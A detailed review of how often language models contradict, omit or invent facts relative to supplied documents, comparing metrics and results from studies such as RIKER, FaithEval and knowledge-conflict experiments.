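# How often language models contradict or ignore the facts in their own context

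## What counts as a failure and how the rate is computed

People often use large language models to work from material they supply. A clinic might supply the transcript of a consultation and ask for a note, or a bank might supply a company's annual filing and ask the model to copy out certain figures. Everything the model receives for one response, including instructions, documents, records and earlier turns of the conversation, is its context. Users generally expect the response to agree with the context and add nothing to it, but responses often fail to do this. Published failure rates run from about 1% to above 90%, and a good part of the spread comes from differences in what researchers count as a failure and what they divide it by.

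The rates matter a great deal when a model is used as an oversight tool, meaning that it grades answers, checks claims against their sources, or reads and summarises records for people. People who rely on such a tool have usually not read the underlying material, so they can't easily tell when the tool is wrong.

### Context and parametric knowledge

A model reads text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, using the context and its parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. Researchers call what a model learned in training, and can state without any document, its parametric knowledge. The output doesn't show where a word came from. If a page of an atlas is in the context and the model answers that the capital of France is Paris, the answer may come from the page, from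 training or from both.

The source shows only when the two disagree, a case known as a knowledge conflict. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) has a short example: the context dates the founding of Google to 2001, and the model answers 1998. That answer is true and unfaithful. Had the model answered 2001, the answer would have been faithful and false. Context-faithfulness is agreement with the supplied context, whether or not the context is true. Sometimes that is exactly what a user wants: somebody who asks what date a witness gave in a statement wants the witness's date, mistaken or not. (Researchers also call a model's written reasoning "faithful" when it reflects the computation that actually produced the answer, which is a separate property from agreement with a document.)

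True additions are harder to classify. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had annotators mark every unsupported passage in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. They separated intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the document, from extrinsic ones, which add material the document lacks. For example, one article about the London mayoral race did not give the year of the election, and a model's summary correctly added that it was 2016. More than 70% of the summaries contained a hallucination, most hallucinations were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, reported that much of the unsupported content they examined was true and argued that it could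 give readers useful background.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes two criteria for failure. Under a faithfulness criterion, an answer fails if it contains any claim c that the reference text R does not support (R ⊭ c). Under a factual-correctness criterion, it fails only if R contradicts some claim (R ⊨ ¬c) or if some specific, checkable claim is false. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from R therefore fails only under the faithfulness criterion.

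The hallucination rate depended heavily on the criterion. When GPT-5.4 graded the same 300 answers under each one, it marked 99% as hallucinated under the faithfulness wording and 59% under the factual wording. A human annotator using the factual criterion marked 51%. The references were short answers, so almost any elaboration went beyond them. The gap would presumably be smaller with a full document as the reference.

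Whether a true addition is a failure depends on what the model was asked to do. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) told their models to include nothing absent from the doctor's note, so every addition is a failure. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, Perez (2026) gave models a computed brief about a neighbourhood and allowed general knowledge for anything the brief didn't cover. Perez therefore scored each claim twice, for source and for correctness. In a worked passage about central Paris, "over 90 restaurants" is a misreading, because the brief records 79. A mention of the Marais counts as acceptable recall, because the name is correct for the location although it isn't in the brief. Three metro stations that aren't in the brief count as a hallucination.

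### Four failures on one document

Suppose the whole context is this invented record:

> R. Osei inspected the Mill Lane bridge on 14 March. Its load limit is 12 tonnes. Two bolts on the north railing were cracked and were replaced the same day. The next inspection is due in September.

A model contradicts the inspection record if it gives the load limit as 20 tonnes when the record states a different limit. It overlooks a fact if its summary for the council describes a routine visit and leaves out the cracked bolts. It invents a fact if it gives the repair cost as £340 when that figure is not in the record. It wrongly declines to answer if it replies that the record gives no date for the next inspection, although the date is there.

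| Failure | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicting a stated value | Answers that differ from the value in the document | Questions whose answer is in the document |
| Overlooking a stated value | Relevant facts that the response leaves out | Relevant facts in the document |
| Inventing a value (fabrication rate) | Specific answers to questions the document cannot answer | Questions the document cannot answer |
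| Declining although the answer is there (over-abstention) | Responses that decline to answer | Questions whose answer is in the document |

Many studies report grounding accuracy, the share of answerable questions that a model gets right. Subtracting it from 100% gives an error rate that combines contradictions with unnecessary refusals. The fabrication rate is computed over unanswerable questions instead, so any overall error rate depends on the mix of questions. A model that errs on 2% of answerable questions and fabricates on 10% of unanswerable ones has an overall error rate of 6% on a test where half the questions are unanswerable, and 2.8% on a test where a tenth are.

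A fabrication rate also needs an over-abstention rate beside it, because a model that declined every question would never fabricate anything. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, handle this by asking each question twice, once with a context that contains the answer and once with a nearly identical context that lacks it. Write y⁺ and y⁻ for the two responses, and sort each into correct (C), wrong (W) or declining (IDK). Then

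- over-answering = P(y⁻ ∈ {C, W})
- over-abstention = P(y⁺ = IDK)
- strict accuracy = P(y⁺ = C and y⁻ = IDK)

A correct answer still counts as over-answering if the model could not have gotten it from the context. Zhang and colleagues track these cases separately as P(y⁻ = C) and call them leakage of internal knowledge.

Studies draw the lines between types of failure differently. Williams and colleagues count an error as a hallucination only if the correct value is absent from the source. If the source has the correct value but the summary gets it wrong, they call the error an inaccuracy. On the bridge record, that makes 20 tonnes an inaccuracy and £340 a hallucination. For data extraction, where a model fills in a form, *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) separates fields that the model explicitly leaves empty from fields that are missing from its output. For the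 bridge record, an explicitly empty "repair cost" would be correct, but a missing "load limit" would be an omission.

### Per question, per sentence, per field, per document

Failure rates can mislead when studies count different units, as two medical studies show. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check 450 model-written notes of primary-care consultations sentence by sentence. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) had no basis in the transcript. Williams and colleagues counted whole documents, and found at least one hallucination in 42% of 100 emergency-department summaries written by a 2023 version of GPT-4. The second rate is nearly thirty times the first, but the two aren't directly comparable because a single hallucination makes a whole document count as a failure.

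But 191 faulty sentences would also put an error in 42% of 450 notes if no note had more than one. If each sentence failed independently, about 35% of the notes would contain an error, and the share would be lower if the faulty sentences were concentrated in certain notes. We therefore can't tell from the published per-sentence figure whether the two studies had similar per-note rates. The studies also defined errors differently. Asgari and colleagues counted every sentence without evidence in the transcript, while Williams and colleagues put contradictions in a separate category. Fifteen of the GPT-4 hallucinations were guesses at words that the hospital had blacked out to protect patients' identities.

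In the study by Asgari and colleagues, the notes left out 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences, an omission rate of 3.45%, or nearly four omissions per note. The denominator includes every sentence of the consultation, whether or not it belonged in a note. The rate would be higher if the denominator included only the relevant sentences.

Counting errors per field similarly lowers the rate. The seven financial filings in ExtractBench hold 9,071 values, about 1,300 each. An error rate of 1% per value would leave around 13 wrong values in the average filing. If one wrong value made the whole filing a failure, the failure rate would be close to 100%.

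Even when the unit is fixed, the failure rate depends on how serious an error must be to count. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of them. Among the notes sampled to test the method, the share ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard applied.

### Three ways of scoring

An experimenter can choose the facts first and generate the documents from them, so that the correct answers are known in advance and a program can do the scoring. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) uses this method. Some of its questions are about entities that appear nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer is a fabrication. The main weakness of the method is that documents made from templates are tidier than real records. It also suits short, definite answers much better than free-form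 summaries.

Editing real passages is a compromise, but it makes the answer key less reliable. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to remove the crucial fact from two sets of 1,000 passages. Two postgraduate students checked the results and found only 762 valid passages in the first set and 791 in the second. Without that check, more than a fifth of the supposedly unanswerable questions would have been invalid.

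Human annotators can score any kind of text, including real records, but they are slow and they miss errors. The reference answers for ExtractBench's 35 documents took 67.9 hours. Missed errors are the more serious weakness when measuring a low rate. In *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of model responses written from supplied documents, annotators marked the words that the documents did not support. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares those labels with a refined set, which has at least one hallucination in 676 responses where the original annotators had marked none. One newly marked error is easy to miss. The source had 100 people ill, 95 of them passengers and 5 crew, but the response had 100 passengers and 5 crew. The refined labels may also contain mistakes, but errors like this one suggest that human annotators undercount.

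An LLM judge, a language model that grades the output, is practical to run on thousands of responses. Its main weakness is that it also works from a context, so it can make any of the four kinds of failure it is meant to count. Omissions are especially hard for it to catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reproduces an instruction that tells the judge to go through each thing in a clinical note that differs in wording from the transcript, which won't turn up facts missing from the note. Researchers usually check a judge against people on a sample. Perez's judge agreed with a human annotator on 85% of 2,203 claims. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.69. Two human annotators in the study by Valjakka and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.81, but on a simpler task with two labels instead of Perez's four.

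### From a rate per question to a set of 100

The lowest fabrication rate that Roig measured, for the best of 35 models under its most favourable settings, was 1.19%. The chance of at least one error in 100 questions, if errors are independent, is

1 − (1 − 0.0119)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70.

So about 70% of such sets would contain at least one invented answer. But the 1.19% rate applies only to questions whose answers are not in the documents. If 10 of the 100 questions are unanswerable in this way, the chance of at least one invented answer falls to about 11%, not counting any errors on the other 90.

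Independence is a strong assumption, because a model may well get several questions about the same confusing passage wrong together. Suppose the 100 questions come in 20 groups of five, and each group is either all right or all wrong. The average is still 1.19 errors per set, but only about 21% of sets now contain any error, and those sets average between five and six errors each. In the extreme case, where all 100 answers are right or wrong together, 1.19% of sets are entirely wrong and the rest have no errors. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) provides some evidence of clustering in practice. It was a small test of three commercial tools on questions about a collection of documents, and it found hallucinations in 12 of 40 responses, which tended to occur together. Where errors cluster like this, assuming independence overstates the chance that a set contains an error, at 70%, and understates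 how many errors an affected set will have.

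## Experiments that ask for facts the documents do not contain

The 1.19% rate comes from the largest experiment of its kind, published in March 2026 by Roig, a researcher at Kamiwaza AI. Roig gave 35 open-weight models (models whose parameters are public) large sets of business documents and asked about people and contract terms that the documents never mention.

### Writing the documents from the answers

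*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2026) describes the method, called RIKER. A program first fills a database with invented people, properties, dates and sums of money, and links them. For example, the agent who closes a lease also appears in the field report on that lease and in a staff evaluation. Templates then turn the database into leases, field reports and evaluations, varying the tone, section order and optional clauses. No language model writes any of the text. In Roig's first study, a 32K set held 110 documents and a 200K set held 637.

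Suppose the database has an entry saying that D. Marsh rents a unit on Quarry Street to P. Lindqvist for $2,150 a month, and that the lease has no pet clause. The program could then ask:

- What is the monthly rent in the Lindqvist lease? The answer is $2,150.
- What is the pet deposit in the Lindqvist lease? There isn't one, so the correct response is "N/A".
- What is the monthly rent in the Abara lease? The name comes from a reserve list that the program never used in the documents, so the correct response is "unknown".

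Questions like the one about Lindqvist's rent measure a model's grounding accuracy, while those about missing fields and missing people together measure its fabrication rate. The missing-field questions are a slightly less clean test than the missing-person ones, because "zero" would be a defensible answer to the question about the pet deposit. Roig separately scores questions that require the model to count, add or compare across many documents.

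Invented names also ensure that a specific answer is never a true fact recalled from training, since no model can have learned Abara's rent there. And because the program can generate new documents whenever it runs, developers can't have trained their models on the test.

The 35 models in the March study had between 1 billion and 480 billion parameters. Each ran eight times at each of four temperature settings, and the experiment processed 172 billion tokens in total. All the models ran with 32K tokens of context, but only 26 could take 128K and 11 could take 200K. Roig also compared makes of chip and found that overall accuracy differed by less than one percentage point across the two main platforms.

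### Fabrication rates and document length

GLM 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate at 32K, at 1.19%. The median was about 25%, and the highest rate, for IBM's Granite 4.0 H Tiny, was 78%. Seven of the 35 models stayed under 10% at 32K, but none of the 11 models tested at 200K did. These are best cases, because Roig took each model's lowest rate over all the temperatures and chips. Choosing the lowest of several noisy measurements biases the result downwards, and most users won't know the best settings for their model.

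Roig writes in the abstract that fabrication "rises steeply with context length, nearly tripling at 128K". The detailed results support a weaker claim. The table gives the lowest rate for some of the models at each length.

| Model | 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
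| Qwen3 235B | 19.8% | 22.1% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.5% | 30.6% | not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 32.2% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | not tested |

The near-tripling describes only GLM 4.5, the best model, and is based on few errors. Most of the published percentages fit a test that asked 126 questions about absent facts at 32K and 180 at 128K, eight times each. If so, GLM 4.5 fabricated 12 of 1,008 responses at 32K and 46 of 1,440 at 128K. A model often repeats its answer when asked the same question again, so the 12 fabrications could come from as few as two questions and the 46 from as few as six.

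Across the 26 models that ran at both lengths, the median change from 32K to 128K was an increase of 3.8 points, or 2.7 points with each model at the setting that gave its best overall accuracy. Seven models did better at 128K. Four of those were weak models that also did badly on answerable questions, but GLM 4.7, a much stronger model, went from 16% to 10%.

Changing the set of questions can shift a model's rate by at least three or four points. In the first study, Roig put four sets of 150 absent-fact questions to ten models, using the same 128K documents. Across the sets, the rate ranged from 11.2% to 18.5% for Qwen3 235B and from 1.2% to 2.7% for GLM 4.5. All the models in the March study answered the same questions at a given length, so a slightly harder set at 128K would have raised most of their rates. The evidence for a general rise between 32K and 128K is therefore weak.

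The evidence is better between 128K and 200K, where nine of the 11 models fabricated answers more often. The median increase was 6 points, but GLM 4.6 went from 14% to about 70% and GLM 4.7 from 10% to 47%. GLM 4.6 also got much worse in the first study, where its rate rose from 10% at 32K to 79% at 200K. In the March study, its grounding accuracy fell from 95% at 32K to 58% at 200K, so it was also missing facts that the documents did contain.

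No model stayed under 10% at 200K, partly because five of the seven that were under 10% at 32K didn't support inputs that long. The other two, GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next, had the same rate at 32K, but at 200K one reached 70% and the other 10%. Anyone planning to use a model on very long inputs would therefore have to test it at that length.

Overall accuracy fell much more consistently than fabrication rose. The median loss from 32K to 128K was 10.4 points, and only one very weak model avoided a loss. Accuracy fell most on questions that combine facts from many documents. For example, Qwen3 Coder 480B got 93% of them right at 32K and 61% at 200K, while its grounding accuracy at 200K was still 82%.

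### Model size and family

Larger models did not reliably fabricate less. At a context length of 32K, the versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters had fabrication rates of 40%, 50% and 27%. At 128K, the rates were 32%, 57% and 31%. The 70-billion version had the highest rate at both lengths, and at 128K the smallest and largest versions were about level.

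Roig concludes that a model's family predicts its fabrication rate better than its size does. Roig goes too far in saying that the Llama models fabricate at high rates "regardless of size", since 27% is a third less than 40%. But a comparison within Alibaba's Qwen3 family supports the general point well. The original 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B versions had rates of 57%, 27%, 21% and 21% at 32K, so increasing size helped only up to 14B. A later release of the 4B model had a rate of 25%, so retraining it helped about as much as doubling its size.

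A model's family doesn't reliably predict how often it fabricates, either. The GLM models are Roig's main example of a family that resists fabrication, yet their fabrication rates at 32K rose with each release, from 1.2% for GLM 4.5 to 7.0% for GLM 4.6 and 16.3% for GLM 4.7.

### Good retrieval without resistance to fabrication

Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the answerable questions correctly at 32K and fabricated answers to 53% of the unanswerable ones. GLM 4.5 Air answered 91% of the answerable questions correctly but fabricated answers to only 6% of the unanswerable ones. A test with only answerable questions would have made the two models look about equally good. These figures are for the setting that gave each model its best overall accuracy.

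Roig describes the two abilities as "weakly correlated", which understates the connection. Across all 35 models, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.7 between grounding accuracy and fabrication rate, mainly because the weakest models do badly on both. But the correlation is little help in choosing between good models, because the 21 models with grounding accuracy above 88% had fabrication rates ranging from under 2% to 53%.

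GLM 4.5 didn't get its low fabrication rate by declining nearly everything, since it answered 98% of the answerable questions correctly.

This gap between the two abilities matters for oversight because a checker often has to report that something is missing. If a reviewer asks a model which passage of a report supports a claim, and no passage does, the model is in the same position as one asked about Abara's rent. Its score on finding passages that exist is weak evidence of how it will respond.

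### Temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At 0 the model always takes the most probable token, and at higher settings it sometimes takes a less probable one. People commonly recommend 0 for factual work. Roig compared four settings (0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0) over 90 combinations of model, length and chip, and found that 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of them. But a temperature above 0 gave the lowest fabrication rate in 48 of the 90 (53%), which Roig takes as evidence against always using 0.

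The count actually favors a temperature of 0, which was best in 42 of the 90 comparisons. Three of the four settings were above 0, so if temperature made no difference, one of those three would be best about 75% of the time, and 0 would be best in only 22 or 23 comparisons. The differences are usually small, though. For example, DeepSeek V3.1's fabrication rate at 128K was 7.7% at temperature 0 and 9.8% at 1.0.

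Temperature had a much larger effect on how often a model repeated itself until it hit the limit on output length. A model that starts repeating itself at temperature 0 tends to continue, and a little randomness can break the loop. At 128K, Llama 3.1 8B had this problem in 14% of its responses at temperature 0 and 2% at temperature 1.0. For GLM 4.7 at 200K, the rates were 2.6% and 0.05%. At 32K, almost no model had the problem. With long documents, a temperature of 0 may therefore lead to slightly fewer fabrications but more unusable responses.

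### What the invented documents leave open

Template documents could make the test too easy or too hard. Real records are messier, which would make it harder to establish that a fact is absent. But few real users give a model dozens of near-identical leases full of similar names, and that similarity may encourage mistakes. Many of the questions also include a format instruction such as "Reply with only the number", which leaves the model little room to decline if the documents contain no such number.

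Roig wrote both studies alone, and nobody has yet replicated the results with a different method. All the documents are in English. The models are the open-weight ones available at the end of 2025, so the study has no figures for proprietary models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. Two experiments from 2024 tested proprietary models, using real questions and passages.

### Real passages with the answer removed

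*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) took questions and passages from ten existing reading-comprehension datasets and had GPT-4o rewrite each passage so that it no longer contained the answer. For example, one rewritten passage compares how many people in Dallas carpooled with how many took public transport in 2015, but the question is about 2009. Another model checked the rewritten passages, then human annotators checked them and agreed in over 98% of cases. This left about 2,400 questions. The prompt told models to use only the passage and to answer "unknown" if it lacked the information.

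Even with that instruction, the best of the 18 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered "unknown" only 62% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 60% of the time. These leading proprietary models of 2024 therefore failed on about 40% of the questions, a higher rate than the median for Roig's open-weight models at 32K, although the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison. FaithEval's rewritten passages are still about the right subject and may nearly answer the question, whereas the people Roig's questions ask about don't appear anywhere in the documents. FaithEval's questions are also about the real world, so a model can fail by giving a true answer that it learned in training.

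Knowledge from training may explain some of the differences between the ten datasets. GPT-4o answered "unknown" to 81% of HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from Wikipedia, but to only 18% of SearchQA questions, which come from quiz shows. Models have probably already seen many of the quiz answers.

FaithEval supports Roig's finding that a model can be good at retrieving facts from a document and still make up facts the document doesn't contain. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium answered 76% of the questions correctly with the original passages, close to the best score of 80%, but only 7% with the rewritten ones. Part of that failure was due to wording, since its score rose to 25% when Ming and colleagues also accepted phrases such as "no information".

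The two tests gave opposite results on model size, though. Llama 3.1 70B did better than Llama 3.1 8B on FaithEval (48% against 38%) but worse in Roig's experiment. Neither test alone is enough to show whether bigger models fabricate less.

Asking models to explain their reasoning step by step improved the scores, and the best model reached 72%. The prompt asked for a brief answer and then the explanation, and the scoring looked for the word "unknown" anywhere in the response. Longer responses are more likely to contain that word, so some of the gain may come from the scoring.

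Telling a model when to decline can also make it decline too often, which the paired questions of Zhang and colleagues can detect. Ming and colleagues found a similar problem when they told models to answer "conflict" if the documents disagreed. On passages with no conflict, this instruction lowered accuracy from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o.

### Sufficient context

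Many products search a collection of documents, put the best matches into the model's context and ask it to answer from those. The answer can be missing by accident, because the search may return pages that are on the right topic but don't answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if some plausible answer follows from the information in it. One can apply this definition without knowing the true answer, and a context can be sufficient even if the answer it supports is false.

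The definition is strict. In their examples, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes it sufficient.

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult questions by hand according to whether the context was sufficient to answer them. Gemini 1.5 Pro reproduced these labels with 93% accuracy, so they used it to sort the questions in larger benchmarks. It classified 55% of the questions in one benchmark, MuSiQue, as having insufficient context. Many of the errors models make on MuSiQue therefore can't be blamed on misreading.

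The hand-labelled questions give the cleanest comparison, although the numbers are small: 63 questions had sufficient context and 52 did not.

| Model | Context | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | sufficient | 84% | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | insufficient | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | sufficient | 83% | 5% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | insufficient | 23% | 62% | 15% |
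| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | sufficient | 86% | 11% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | insufficient | 10% | 54% | 37% |

When the context was insufficient, the three models still answered between 38% and 50% of the time. That is close to the failure rates of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on FaithEval, which is some evidence that deliberately edited passages don't exaggerate the problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate of wrong answers of the three when the context was sufficient, at 3%, but its rate rose to 37% when the context was insufficient.

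On the larger benchmarks, leading models answered between 35% and 62% of the questions correctly despite insufficient context. Some of those answers came from training and some from lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. In other cases the documents supplied one missing link and the model filled in the rest from training, or the automatic rater had mislabelled the context. A product that blocked every answer with insufficient context would therefore lose many correct ones. That would probably be a drawback for a general question-answering service, but a tool that reports what a case file contains should not fill gaps with information from training.

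Joren and colleagues also found that models declined fewer questions when given documents. GPT-4o declined 34% of questions without documents and 31% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped from 100% to 19%. Much of that drop is desirable, because the documents often contain the answer. But models may also become more likely to answer when the documents don't help, and the wrong answers in the table are consistent with that.

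Training a model to decline can make it decline less often. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, on 2,000 questions, replacing 400 of the answers with "I don't know". Before this training, the model declined 12% of the MuSiQue questions and got 59% wrong. Afterwards it declined about 2% and got about 75% wrong. When it was trained on the same questions with all the real answers left in, it never declined, so the replaced answers helped a little, but not enough to offset the other 1,600. The result suggests that a customer can't easily train a finished model to resist fabrication. It is compatible with Roig's view that this resistance comes from training, since large developers train on far more data and by other methods.

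### Newer proprietary models

Most of the proprietary models in these experiments date from 2024, and newer results are hard to interpret. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on models trained at the information company Thomson Reuters, tested models released in 2026 on FaithEval's questions about missing and conflicting information. On the report's combined factuality measure, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 71%, GPT-5.4 scored 68% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 60%. These scores don't measure how often the models made up answers, because a model could also lose points by failing to notice a conflict between two documents.

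## Experiments with documents that contradict what the model has learned

When a document uses invented names, as Roig's leases do, a model's training can neither help it answer nor conflict with the document. To measure how often parametric knowledge overrides a document, researchers need facts that the model can already state. They ask the model a question without a document and record its answer, then change that fact in a passage and ask again with the changed passage in the context. The second answer can match the passage, the first answer or neither.

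### Swapping one name for another

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) altered passages automatically. Their program replaced every mention of a question's answer in a passage with something else of the same kind, such as another person or date. In one altered passage, the United States entered the First World War by declaring war on Taiwan instead of Germany. A model that still answers "Germany" is relying on what it learned in training. The experiment counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain the errors.

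Their main measure is the memorisation ratio,

M = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ),

where pₒ is the share of responses giving the original answer and pₛ the share giving the substitute. Suppose a model answers "Germany" 20 times in 100, "Taiwan" 50 times and something else 30 times. The ratio is 20/70, or about 29%. It ignores the 30 other answers, although they don't match the passage either.

Longpre and colleagues mostly tested T5, a Google model that they trained further on sets of questions and passages. After training on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, T5 gave the original answer up to 20% of the time and the substitute rarely more than half the time. After training on questions about news stories, it gave the original answer up to 75% of the time. The memorisation ratio was highest on questions that had appeared in training, and it rose with model size across four versions from 60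 million to 11 billion parameters. Unclear passages probably caused some of the failures. People who read a sample of the altered passages picked out the intended answer 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the originals.

Training seems to matter a great deal. Adding altered passages to the training data cut the problem to a negligible level. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports memorisation below 3.6% on Natural Questions, and below 8.5% on a set of trivia questions, for a model that saw several passages per question during training. Memorisation rose when the retrieved passages contained the answer less often, a setting in which a model can benefit from learning to ignore them.

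However, a low ratio doesn't always mean that a model follows its context, because the model may never have learned the original answer. For example, a model that knows nothing about the First World War won't answer "Germany" from memory. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) discusses this limitation.

### From 47% to 96%

*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie et al., 2024) found nearly the opposite using fluent passages that argued for the false answer. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), models followed those passages about 96% of the time when they had no other evidence, while the seven models in the 2021 study ignored the document about 47% of the time. The gap between the two studies is real, but no single figure describes the 2021 results very well, since T5's rate was 20% with one training set and 75% with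 the other.

Later work mostly supports the finding that false passages are persuasive. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) cites *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) among the studies in which false context overrode a model's correct answer. But as *Harnessing the Unseen* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2025) points out, Xie and colleagues also found that models given evidence on both sides tended to choose the answer they had learned.

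Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, argues that such results conflict only because the experiments put models in three different situations, or "regimes". When a model is only given a document, whether it follows the document depends on the document's quality. When the model has already committed to an answer, or has evidence for both answers, the outcome depends on how well it learned the fact. When the instructions name the source to use, they matter most. On this account, the 2021 passages were unconvincing because the text around the swapped name still fitted the original name, while the fluent passages had no such mismatch.

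Jeripity Venkata tested the account on five recent models with 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. The false document was a single sentence of the form "The director of [film] is [wrong name]". It came either on its own or after the model had answered the question in an earlier turn. In a further test on 100 of the questions, the model had instructions either to use only the document or to use its own knowledge and treat the document as possibly wrong. The table gives the share of responses that followed the false sentence.

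| Model | Sentence alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |

The last two columns appear to leave out responses that matched neither answer, because the paper elsewhere allows for rates as low as 91% under the document-only instruction. In the condition where DeepSeek's rate was 53.4%, about a quarter of its responses matched neither answer, so it kept its own answer only about a fifth of the time.

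The results support two parts of the account. Instructions had by far the largest effect, and a model that had already given its own answer was more likely to keep it if the fact was well known. GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer 95% of the time with obscure subjects and 71% of the time with popular ones. (Jeripity Venkata's discussion of safety mistakenly gives 95% as the figure for well-known facts.) The switching rate was 31 points lower with popular subjects for Llama, and under 2 points lower for Gemini. The earlier answer had to be a real turn in the conversation. When the prompt merely told the proprietary models what they had said, they followed the false sentence at least 94% of the time.

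Jeripity Venkata never varied the quality of the document, so the part of the explanation that is supposed to reconcile the 2021 and 2024 results remains untested. If anything, the results count against it. The false sentences were crude, and a few were absurd, such as one that named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Four of the five models still followed them at least 94% of the time, however well known the subject. It seems more likely that the models changed. Longpre and colleagues trained theirs on narrow sets of questions, whereas current models are trained extensively to follow instructions and use what people give them.

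Some evidence supports the idea that leftover traces matter, however. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Kortukov and colleagues in which models updated their answers more readily with real documents than with synthetic ones, but were more likely to keep the old answer if it appeared anywhere in the context. Settling the question would require testing the same models on both swapped and fluent passages.

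The near-perfect rates also overstate how often the documents overrode what the models knew. Without a document, the five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases the false sentence replaced a wrong answer or a guess.

### Copying, reading and recalling

Sun and colleagues found that telling a model to use only the document does not solve the problem, although the 100% column suggests it does. They started from questions with at least two documented answers, asked each model every question in several wordings, and kept a question only if the model consistently gave one answer and rejected the other. They then paired the question with a passage that agreed with the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact,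 the plausible alternative is the pull of Mars's gravity and the absurd one is a dance party.

The study then used the same passages for several tasks. In one, the model had to copy out the sentence containing the answer, and contradictions made little difference. In another, the model had to answer from the passage alone, which usually took some paraphrase or inference. On this task, all six models did worse when the passage contradicted what they had learned, even though the instructions told them to ignore their own beliefs. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, scoring about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. The other five were small open-weight models, so the study provides little evidence of how common such a large drop is among leading models.

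The difference in tasks probably explains the conflict with Jeripity Venkata's 100%. When a one-sentence document states the answer, the model has almost nothing to do but copy it. Real documents often require some interpretation, and that seems to be when parametric knowledge affects the answer.

Contradictions also interfered when a model was told to ignore the passage. Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to rely on its own knowledge instead, and it gave its usual answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it absurdly and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. GPT-5.5 did far better under a similar instruction in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, but that prompt warned that the document might contain errors, and the document was only one sentence long.

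Repeating the passage several times made models more likely to follow it when they were supposed to answer only from the document, and it reduced their use of their own knowledge only a little when the task called for that knowledge. Adding an explanation of why the passage differed from the model's view also helped on the document-only task, but did more harm than repetition when models were supposed to ignore the passage.

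### Writing text from altered data

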